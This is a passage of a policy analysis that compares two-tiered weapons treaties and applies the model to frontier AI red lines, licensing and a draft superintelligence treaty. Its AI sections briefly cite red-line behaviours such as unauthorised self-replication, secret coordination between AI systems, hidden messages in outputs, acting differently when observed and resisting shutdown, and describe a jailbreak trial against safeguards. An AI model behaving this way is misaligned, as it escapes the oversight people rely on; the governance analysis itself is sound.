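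|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incendiary weapons protocol (1980) | 117 | All joined | Attacks on civilians, and air-dropped incendiaries against targets among civilians | Most use against soldiers, and some ground-launched use near civilians |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | All joined | All chemical weapons | Toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, with declarations and inspections |
| Amended mines protocol (1996) | 107 | All joined | Mainly anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find | Other mines, on conditions |
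| Mine ban treaty (1997) | 162 | None joined | All anti-personnel mines | Anti-vehicle mines, and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | 112 | None joined | Nearly all cluster munitions | A few designs with heavy, self-guiding submunitions |
| Draft cluster munitions protocol (2011) | Not adopted | All supported it | Munitions made before 1980 | Newer munitions with a safeguard |

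Bruun counts all five treaties as two-tiered, but their requirements serve different purposes. Members of the mine ban must destroy their stocks and clear their minefields, and neither duty makes any anti-personnel mine legal. The 1996 protocol, by contrast, sets conditions for using mines.

### Landmines

In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their protocol on mines. According to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, the new rules "regulate, but do not ban" the weapons. When armies lay anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded fields, at least nine in ten must self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must disable nearly all the rest within 120 days. Governments could delay complying with some of the technical requirements for up to nine years, and China, Pakistan and Russia did.

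The compromise attracted states with large armies and dangerous borders. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists China, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States among the states that attached declarations when they joined.

The 1996 decisions on mines disappointed almost everyone who wanted a ban. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) recalls "widespread dismay" at the end of the conference. Maslen and Herby were both on the Red Cross delegation to the talks that later produced the ban. According to Global Policy Forum, the Red Cross called the decisions "woefully inadequate" and objected to defining an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. Under that definition, a manufacturer could build a mine that worked against both people and vehicles, then argue that people were only its secondary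 target.

In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. In December 1997, 122 governments signed it (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

The United States had wanted changes first, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that Australia, Germany and Spain would have supported some of the American demands, but most governments wanted no exceptions. Delegates said privately that even a much weaker text would not bring in China or Russia, so they saw no point in weakening it for the United States. They thought other forums could get all three countries to negotiate.

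American membership would have mattered more than this argument implied. In 2024, for example, the United States announced that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, which a member could not lawfully have done. But an exception for Korea would have let every government with a hostile neighbour argue for its own.

The mine ban soon had more members than the CCW's milder rules. The CCW had been open since 1981, but SIPRI counted only 57 ratifications by the end of 1995. Several heavily mined countries, such as Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia, had not joined. The mine ban still has 55 more members than the CCW's 1996 protocol. The milder rules did not attract more states overall, but they did attract the states with the most mines to give up.

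The ban also influenced some governments that refused to sign it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that the United States stopped producing anti-personnel mines and used them only once in the treaty's lifetime, in Afghanistan in 2002. Counting only member states would miss this restraint. Global Rift, citing the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all.

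Much of this progress is now in danger. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland left in early 2026. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Abramson describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to produce new mines. The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals and 162 after Lebanon joined in May 2026 (HI, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty as 162nd State Party*, 2026). In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the policy restricting American use of mines to Korea.

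A regulated tier might have kept the five in the treaty if it had allowed marked minefields along a border. But a treaty that allowed those would have closely resembled the 1996 protocol, to which all five still belong. When they left the ban, they became free to use mines again, but only under the protocol's conditions. The protocol might make leaving the ban easier to defend, since a minister can promise to use mines responsibly, but the five governments' stated reason for leaving was Russia.

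Russia also belongs to the 1996 protocol, but it still laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale. The protocol allows most mine use if the army meets certain conditions, and outsiders can rarely check in wartime whether it has. Russia's membership therefore achieved much less than it might appear to.

A sympathetic government can also stay out of a treaty because a rival has not joined. Armenia supports the mine ban treaty but makes full participation depend on similar commitments from its neighbours, according to a list of non-members' positions published by the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025). Adding a regulated tier would help little in such cases unless it brought in the neighbours.

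Most of the harm now occurs in countries outside the ban. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. Just over half of them were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which is a member.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill civilians years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons.

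The Convention's ban on cluster munitions excludes a narrow group of weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms, detect and attack a single target, and have electronic mechanisms for self-destruction and self-deactivation. This exclusion helped governments such as Germany's, which had weapons of this kind. It did not weaken the ban much, because the requirements rule out most of the features that make cluster munitions dangerous to civilians.

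A clause in the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows members to fight alongside non-members. America's allies had feared that joining would prevent them from taking part in NATO operations. Critics worried that members could end up helping with cluster munition attacks, but several allies might have stayed out without the clause.

In November 2011 the United States, with support from China, India, Israel and Russia, tried to add a weaker protocol to the CCW. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Governments could have kept newer ones with at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism, and continued using those without one for up to twelve years.

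Supporters argued that the draft protocol would cover the countries with most of the world's cluster munitions. By the American estimate, states outside the 2008 ban held more than 85 per cent of them, and those states were not going to join the ban. The United States said the protocol would immediately prohibit about a third of its own stockpile. Supporters thought rejecting the draft would give up real reductions for the sake of a treaty that the main users had refused to sign.

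Opponents replied that most of the munitions due for immediate prohibition were old and unreliable, so armies would soon have scrapped them anyway. They also thought the protocol would legitimise the rest, because governments that used newer cluster munitions could say they were obeying international law. Without the protocol, those governments had to defend using a weapon that over a hundred governments had agreed to ban. The Red Cross was particularly concerned that states would set a precedent by adopting humanitarian rules weaker than those in a treaty already in force.

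On the last day, Costa Rica spoke for about 50 governments that opposed the draft, more than enough to defeat it under the consensus rule. Supporters of a ban therefore used the same veto that Russia and the United States later used against the text on autonomous weapons.

It's hard to say who was right. Members of the 2008 treaty would have remained bound by it, so the new protocol could not have made their own use legal. Experience with mines also counts against the fear of legitimising the weapons, since the United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines even though the 1996 protocol allowed it to continue. But governments wrote the weak mines protocol before the ban, so in 1997 it looked like a step towards one. The ban's preamble, in the text reproduced by the National Academies, welcomes the protocol and calls for its early ratification. A similar protocol in 2011 would have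 looked like a step back because the 2008 treaty already existed.

The holdouts made no comparable international commitment afterwards. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. The draft might not have prevented much of this. Even if it had entered into force in 2012, a government that took the full twelve years it allowed could have kept using newer munitions without safeguards until 2024.

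The ban has gained few members recently. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave, and a year later Vanuatu became the 112th party, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency.

### Incendiary weapons

Photographs of napalm victims in Vietnam increased pressure for a ban on incendiary weapons. Several governments asked for a complete ban in the 1970s, but the protocol adopted in 1980 does not ban any type. Members can make, store and sell all of them, and can usually use them against enemy soldiers.

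The protocol restricts the use of incendiary weapons near civilians. It forbids using air-delivered incendiaries against a military target within a "concentration of civilians", such as a town or refugee camp. It allows ground-launched incendiaries against such a target if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions.

Suppose an army wants to burn a fuel depot on an industrial estate inside a city. It cannot legally drop an incendiary bomb from a plane, but if it fires incendiary rockets from a truck, its lawyers can argue that the attack is allowed because the estate's fence and access road separate the depot from the surrounding houses. The distinction does not protect the people in those houses, since a salvo of rockets can spread fire over a wider area than a single bomb. It made more sense when the best-known incendiary attacks came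 from aircraft.

The definition leaves a second gap. It covers only munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, and expressly excludes those with incidental incendiary effects, such as smoke shells and flares. White phosphorus ignites in air and can burn a person to the bone whatever the shell was designed to do, but armies usually classify white phosphorus shells as smoke munitions. The Red Cross raised a similar objection to the words "primarily designed" in the 1996 mines protocol, and the negotiators of the mine ban dropped "primarily" from their definition.

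The protocol leaves out a third group of weapons, those that combine fire with blast, fragments or armour penetration and are not specifically designed to burn people. An army can therefore use such a weapon against vehicles without being bound by the restrictions, even if soldiers or bystanders burn.

The United States joined the protocol in 2009 with a reservation, a statement by which a state excludes or changes part of a treaty for itself. It kept the right to use incendiary weapons against targets among civilians when it judged that they would cause less harm than other weapons. One plausible case is a store of biological weapons, where an ordinary bomb might spread the germs but a very hot fire would destroy them. The reservation leaves this judgement to the attacker, which the protocol's ban was meant to prevent. Several European governments formally objected.

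Governments have known about these gaps for years. Human rights groups documented white phosphorus in Gaza in 2009, ground-launched incendiary rockets in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and many incendiary attacks in Syria. Not all of these cases tested the protocol, because Israel and Syria do not belong to it. In 2021 many CCW parties wanted to discuss whether the protocol was still adequate, but Russia helped to block even a discussion. Amendments need consensus in practice, so any party that benefits from a gap can block attempts to close it.

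The protocol requires few changes in military practice beyond a limit on bombing towns with incendiaries, so its large membership is weak evidence that states are drawn to treaties that combine bans with regulation.

### Chemical weapons

An earlier and simpler treaty, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their production or storage. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with them, or to use them against non-members. By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents, and Iraq, a member of the protocol, was using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran.

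Members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must also destroy any they have. But much of the chemical industry handles substances that can kill. Factories make plastics with phosgene, which killed many thousands of soldiers in the First World War. Banning phosgene outright would have closed those factories, while leaving it out of the treaty would have let armies stockpile it.

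Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel. A factory can therefore store phosgene to make plastics, but an army that fills shells with it breaks the treaty.

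This definition also covers chemicals that the negotiators did not list, including ones that had not yet been invented. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists because waterworks and factories use so much of it. The treaty still made it illegal for Syrian helicopters to drop chlorine on towns, without any amendment.

Outsiders can't easily tell what a chemical will be used for, so the treaty also requires declarations and inspections. An annex sorts the chemicals that need the most attention into three schedules, based on how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them.

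| | Examples | Peaceful uses | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Very few, mainly research and medicine | At most one tonne per country; no transfers to non-members |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Declarations and inspections above set amounts; no trade with non-members |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics and other bulk products | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, inspections above 200; buyers outside the treaty must certify their use |

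The threshold amounts matter to companies because they exempt most small users of scheduled chemicals from declarations and inspections. Some large plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals must also be declared and opened to inspection, since they could switch to making weapons. Before the pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, did about 240 a year at industrial sites. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

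#### Why companies accepted inspectors

Chemical companies had reasons to oppose the Chemical Weapons Convention, since inspectors might see trade secrets and declarations cost money. But the companies earned little from chemical weapons, and the Iran-Iraq War had embarrassed the industry because Iraq had bought ingredients and equipment from Western suppliers. A clear line between weapons and legitimate products would help protect the industry's reputation.

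Governments also brought companies into the negotiations early. In 1989, industry representatives from many countries met officials in Canberra and supported a ban. Companies opened plants for trial inspections, from which negotiators learned what inspectors needed to see. The final rules protect confidential information and let a site limit access to sensitive areas if it can show by other means that it is obeying the treaty.

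The trade rules made staying out expensive, because companies in a country that did not join would lose their customers for Schedule 2 chemicals in every member state. The American industry association estimated that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports, and it lobbied the Senate to ratify. Treaty theorists expect benefits reserved for members, such as this access to trade, to widen participation. The treaty could restrict this trade because it covered products that companies already sold.

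#### Why the large powers accepted the ban

The United States and the Soviet Union had other reasons to support a ban on chemical weapons. Both had nuclear weapons and did not need chemical ones for deterrence. Gas was of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits. Much of the American stockpile was old and leaking, and in 1985 Congress had ordered the military to destroy most of it. Both governments also worried that poorer countries would acquire chemical weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones.

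In negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States at first wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. It also wanted the right to retaliate with chemical weapons if attacked with them. President George H. W. Bush gave up both demands in May 1991. If the treaty had included them, it would have made an exception for the strongest powers, and other governments would have had less reason to disarm.

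The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force. If the Senate had delayed, the United States would have had no seat on the OPCW's first governing council and no say in hiring inspectors, while the treaty's trade restrictions would still have applied to American companies.

The industry rules therefore helped remove an obstacle, and their trade restrictions gave companies a reason to support ratification. But the rules do not explain why Washington and Moscow were willing to give up the weapons. Licensing civilian chemical plants would hardly have persuaded the generals if they had considered nerve gas essential.

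By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the treaty, though Israel had signed it without ratifying. Membership did not guarantee compliance. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and OPCW investigators later found its air force responsible for several chemical attacks. In 2018 a Soviet-developed Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in England. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

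### Terms that protected the bans

The chemical ban got much of its strength from a general prohibition with listed exceptions. A government that wants to keep a toxic chemical has to show that its purpose and quantity fall within one of them. By contrast, the incendiary protocol's rules apply only to weapons that meet a narrow definition. Bruun finds that past prohibitions have rested on a weapon's physical description, function, effects or use, so negotiators can write one without a clearly defined class of objects.

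Exceptions still need limits. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-like gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could point to the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement. In 2021 the convention's members decided by 85 votes to 10 that the exception does not cover police use of such chemicals in aerosol form. An open-ended exception, such as one for "legitimate security purposes", would have been much harder to narrow.

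The mine and cluster munition bans forbid reservations, and so does the main text of the chemical treaty. This stops governments from joining a ban while exempting themselves from its most important part, as many did under the Geneva Protocol, but it can also keep governments from joining. The United States might not have joined the incendiary protocol without its reservation, though that reservation let it opt out of one of the protocol's main rules.

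Governments under pressure look for other ways around a strict treaty. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine ban during its war with Russia. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. Abramson reports that the other members rejected Ukraine's decision. The withdrawal rule prevents governments from leaving when they most want to, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave before one starts, and the five countries that left were all at peace.

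The chemical treaty puts technical details in annexes, which its members can amend more easily than the main text, because those details change faster than a ban should. If the governing council recommends a change to the schedules, it takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, a meeting of all members can decide by a two-thirds vote. After the poisoning in England, members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019. The agents were already illegal as weapons, but the listing brought them under the declaration rules. Members had earlier used the annex procedure to relax the advance notice rule for shipping tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, because it was delaying medical tests. Since the procedure can weaken controls as well as strengthen them, it matters that the prohibition itself is in the main text, which is much harder to amend.

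Putting the mine ban in a separate treaty protected it from bargaining. The United States, China and Russia had already accepted the restrictions in the 1996 protocol, so the ban's supporters did not have to weaken their own text to keep those governments under some rules. But separate treaties also let governments join only the easier one. Under the chemical treaty, by contrast, a country that wanted normal trade in Schedule 2 chemicals had to accept the whole ban. A single treaty works better when its regulated part offers benefits that reluctant governments want. Otherwise, separate treaties work better.

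Voting rules affected both how the bans were written and how they later worked. The conference that negotiated the mine ban in Oslo could adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority. It adopted the treaty without a vote, but no single government could block the text, and the United States left with its main demands unmet. In 2018 the chemical treaty's members voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. Majority voting kept Russia from blocking this decision and the one on police use, as it could have under consensus, but an outvoted member may stop cooperating.

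### How far four cases can go

The chemical treaty is enough to show that a regulated tier need not weaken a ban, but four cases are too few to show how often pairing the two helps. The four are not a random sample. They are well-known treaties and disputes about weapons, and three of them passed through the CCW. The cluster munition campaign also copied much of its strategy from the mine campaign, so those two cases are largely not independent.

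Military usefulness, rather than the regulated tier, could explain most of the pattern. The large powers gave up chemical weapons, which they had little need for, and kept mines and cluster munitions, which their generals valued. Bruun likewise judges that nothing seems to have shaped past agreements more than national interests and strategic concerns. To separate the two explanations, one would want a weapon that the large powers valued highly but gave up in exchange for a well-designed regulated tier, and none of the four cases provides one.

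The conclusion depends on which treaties are compared. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has almost as many members as the chemical treaty but no inspectors or licensing system for laboratories, so a ban can become nearly universal without a developed system for regulating what it permits. However, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after joining. The comparison suggests that inspecting civilian industry may do more to help verify compliance than to attract members. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would count in favour of pairing, since it offers members help with civilian nuclear power under inspection and nearly every country has joined. But it also lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, so its most powerful members did not accept the prohibition for themselves.

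## What would each tier contain for frontier AI?

The negotiators of the mine and chemical weapons treaties knew what they wanted to ban. For frontier AI, governments would first have to decide whether to ban what people do with a model, what the model does, or what it is able to do. A ban on a capability can make it illegal to release a model or even to train it, while a ban on a use leaves the model legal.

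### The proposed red lines

Well-known AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, called for red lines in AI development at a meeting in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The World Economic Forum (2025) gave examples of behaviour that red lines could forbid: replicating without authorisation, breaking into computer systems, and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction.

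The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives ten examples of red lines, six on uses of AI and four on its behaviour. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular list, and wants scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) adds proposals from the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025. In a closed session there, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in seven domains. The proposals gathered "notable support" but not full consensus. The Future Society also helps run the Global Call, so the overlap between the two lists is weak evidence that experts in general agree.

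The Global Call describes AI behaviour as "what the AI systems can do", which combines behaviour with capability. A model has the capability to write malicious software if it could do so under some conditions, but it shows the behaviour only if it writes such software when people ask. Developers can train a model to refuse, or add filters that block its answers. Both change the model's behaviour but leave most of the capability in place.

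The table sorts examples from both lists into the seven Athens domains. Some could go in more than one column.

| Domain | Ban on a use | Ban on a behaviour | Ban on a capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | Passing off an AI system as a human | Encouraging self-harm or suicide | Public release of models that can generate sexual images of children or persuade better than any human |
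| Loss of control | Giving a model control of the computers it runs on | Coordinating secretly with other AI systems | Models that can copy or improve themselves without authorisation, or that nobody can shut down |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | | Giving answers that help someone make a weapon | Deploying systems that facilitate such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Giving unaudited models access to sensitive data | | Deploying models that can hide messages in their outputs; uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt infrastructure |
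| Critical infrastructure | Letting a model run a power grid without human intervention | | |
| Autonomous weapons and military escalation | Attacking people without meaningful human control; letting AI launch nuclear weapons | | |
| Human rights and justice | Letting AI decide criminal sentences; political surveillance | | |

The last three domains consist almost entirely of bans on uses, and most of those have little to do with frontier models. A court could hand sentencing to quite a simple program, for example. Licensing the most capable models would neither enforce such a ban nor compensate a government for accepting it. Pairing red lines with a regulated tier matters mainly for the bans on behaviour and capability, because those restrict the same models that a licensing authority would supervise.

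Several entries are also less absolute than "red line" suggests. The Athens proposal on sensitive data would deny access only to frontier models "that have not undergone rigorous security audits". The Global Call would ban self-replication only when it lacks "explicit human authorization". Both are licensing conditions, because a true prohibition would apply however carefully the owner operated the system. The ban on models that nobody can shut down is closer to a true prohibition.

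### What each kind of ban reaches

A ban on a particular use of AI mostly takes effect after someone has broken it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". It gives the example of sexual images of children. The developer's choices about training data and safety training determine whether a model can produce them, but the person who generates them may live in any country where the model is available. Police there can prosecute that person but may have no power over the developer. Prosecution after a harm such as an engineered pandemic would be of little use.

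A capability ban can apply before anyone is hurt, but it also takes away the capability's good uses. For example, a model that finds unknown software flaws can help both attackers and the companies trying to fix those flaws. Tests can show that a model is capable of dangerous behaviour, but they can't easily rule out that capability, because the testers may have failed to elicit it. Participants in Athens also worried about models that behave differently when they detect that they are being observed.

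A behaviour ban would let developers keep a dangerous capability as long as the model does not use it. The Future Society reports the view that no guardrail can stop every jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules. If one bad answer breaks the ban, governments would have to prohibit nearly every large language model. A ban that tolerates a small failure rate needs someone to set and measure that rate, which turns the red line into the kind of safety standard that a regulated tier would contain.

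### What a licence could require

A licensing authority needs a way to decide which models require a licence. It could use the amount of computation in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A company can estimate the total before training starts, so it knows in advance whether it must apply. But the total is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to get more from the same computation. A capability threshold, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, is closer to what governments care about, but nobody knows the score until the model exists. The authority could use both, requiring a company to apply if its training computation passes a set level and then using test results to decide whether to grant the licence.

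The proposals from Athens would cover most of a model's life. Companies that rent out computing power would log and disclose large AI workloads, so regulators would know where training was happening. Before release, testers independent of the industry would evaluate the model, a requirement that had strong consensus. The developer would also make a tamper-proof record of the model's capabilities and restrictions, which inspectors could later compare with the model in use. After release, there would be continuous monitoring, incident reports and regular checks by outsiders. Regulators could add security standards to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

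Participants also discussed a proposal for private certifiers to do the testing. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk and license the certifiers, who would check each model against that level. A developer whose model fails could lose its licence to operate. Governments would not have to hire hundreds of specialists, and product safety already works partly this way. But certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, so governments would need to check them too.

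Setting the acceptable level of risk may be harder than building the testing system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why. Nuclear engineers can break a reactor accident down into the failure of particular pumps and valves, estimate the likelihood of each failure, and combine the estimates. That method assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose model works in too many settings for anyone to write such a list, and there is no consensus on the best available method. A treaty could therefore require every developer to assess its risks and still leave each country to decide what counts as a good assessment.

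Governments could begin with limits that companies have already set for themselves. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of a model with critical hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Regulators could hold companies to such promises, as the Athens participants recommended. But because a company can rewrite its own policy, a treaty would have to state the limits in its own text.

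### A draft agreement with both tiers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from November 2025, puts the two tiers into treaty language. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with methods like today's. They want a halt that could last for decades, while existing AI stays in use.

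Article I forbids members from developing superintelligence or allowing activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely wait for a model to meet that definition before acting. The authors would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so they limit computation instead. Other articles extend the same approach to chips and research.

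| Article | Activity | Prohibited | Permitted under supervision | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Below 10²² FLOP |
| IV | Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Below 10²² FLOP |
| V | Keeping AI chips | Clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, outside declared facilities | The same clusters in declared facilities | Smaller sets of chips |
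| VII | Running existing models | On large clusters whose use inspectors cannot verify | On monitored clusters | On smaller sets of chips |
| VIII | AI research | Work that the treaty's technical body classifies as prohibited | Work that it classifies as controlled | Applications such as medical diagnosis |

Companies had already built models that the upper limit would have stopped them from training. DeepSeek-V3, which the authors placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. The draft doesn't ban existing models, so users could keep running it. Developers had released the weights of many existing models, so nobody could recall every copy.

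Article IV treats the middle band much more strictly than most licensing proposals. A developer must report its code, data and planned computation before training starts. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can pause the run if worrying abilities appear, and Article XIII lets it test the finished model.

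Articles V to VII make the limits enforceable by controlling chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a developer with that many outside the monitored facilities would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft therefore tolerates small clusters. Article VI requires monitoring of new chips from the factory onwards and a presumption against selling them to non-members, which gives governments that want AI chips a reason to join. Under Article VII, inspectors would check that the larger clusters were running existing models instead of training new ones.

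Article VIII restricts research on better general training methods and more efficient chips because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve what had taken nine times as much computation when the treaty began, so the same limit would allow much more capable models. Under Article IX, officials could interview researchers to check that they were complying.

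Even in the prohibited tier, Article IV lets the technical body authorise training above the upper limit for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe". The United States and China could each veto an exception, but the ban on large training runs is still partly a licensing system. Under Article X, members can demand inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. Each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, whom the same article protects.

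The remaining articles place heavy demands on other governments. Article XIV lets the council amend the treaty without their consent. Article XII allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or even bomb a project to build superintelligence, whether or not the host country has joined.

One of the draft's assumptions is out of date. In August 2025 the authors judged that existing models could not obviously speed up work on superintelligence by much, so the treaty could focus on training and leave most use alone. They warned that more capable models would also require controls on use, which would be more invasive. Companies have since released many stronger models, and a treaty signed today would count all of them as existing models.

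### When the limits would end

MIRI's draft has no expiry date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, from July 2026, examines how governments would decide to loosen such a limit. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training computation. Whenever the members meet a "relaxation condition", they raise the cap, which moves some training runs out of the prohibited tier.

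The paper rates possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how much sovereignty they leave to members, how easily members can verify them, and whether earlier treaties used them. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but its arrival is no evidence that AI has become safer, and companies could spend the months before it preparing to race. A run of years without serious AI accidents is also easy to check, but it is poor evidence about the stronger models the treaty had prevented, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident on purpose. A council of safety experts might judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict.

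The recommended agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its restrictions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. The notice period is short because the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, and members would not want to be bound by the treaty while an outsider caught up.

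MIRI's draft requires a country to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing and to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Those terms would deter most governments from leaving, but they might also deter most from joining. The version with four months' notice is easier to sign, but it gives the other members much less time to react.

Both designs treat the ban as temporary, whereas a red line is supposed to hold whatever the benefits. A cap on computation is therefore better described as a pause. The paper suggests that limits on particular capabilities, such as autonomous self-replication, might not need conditions for relaxing them because they target the danger directly. But nobody has yet specified capability levels that developers could not game.

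### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company trains a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company then adds safeguards by training the model to refuse such requests and filtering its answers. The table shows how five possible rules would treat the model, and what would change if the company published the weights, letting anyone download them and remove the safeguards.

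| Rule | Before safeguards | After safeguards | With published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may make biological weapons | Model is legal | Model is legal | Model is legal |
| Models must not give answers that help make them | Prohibited | Permitted if refusals are reliable enough | Prohibited once users remove the safeguards |
| Nobody may deploy a system that facilitates them | Company may train and keep the model but not release it | Company may release it | Prohibited |
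| Nobody may build a model capable of helping | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| MIRI's limits on training computation | Depends mainly on computation | Depends mainly on computation | Depends mainly on computation |

The third rule follows the Global Call's wording, which covers deployment but not development. Under that rule the company could keep an unprotected model on its own servers, where thieves might steal it. The fourth would require the company to remove the knowledge from the model, perhaps by leaving parts of biology out of the training data. That might make the model less useful for vaccine research. Because MIRI's limits depend on size, they could put a large but harmless model in the prohibited tier and a small but dangerous one in the middle band, though the technical body could pause the smaller model's training.

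The second and third rules both depend on whether the safeguards work. The Future Society recommends "uplift studies" to measure whether a model makes people better at manipulation, and the same method could test safeguards. Researchers would give volunteers safe tasks that require similar skills, and compare those who have the model with those who don't. If, hypothetically, 5 per cent succeeded without the model, 30 per cent with the unprotected model and 6 per cent with the protected one, the safeguards would have removed nearly all the advantage for ordinary users.

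A determined attacker may be better than a volunteer tester at getting past a system's safeguards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected system. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all ten. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found methods that worked on all ten. These results date from 2025 and are weak evidence about the best safeguards now, but they show how a system can pass a long test and fail soon afterwards.

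A licensing authority would therefore need the power to withdraw its approval. If someone published a reliable jailbreak, a model could move from the regulated tier to the prohibited one within a day, and the company would have to fix it or switch it off. The company could do neither for copies that people had downloaded. This red line practically needs a regulated tier, because without testing and monitoring nobody could tell whether a model had crossed it.

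### One text, separate protocols or a default ban

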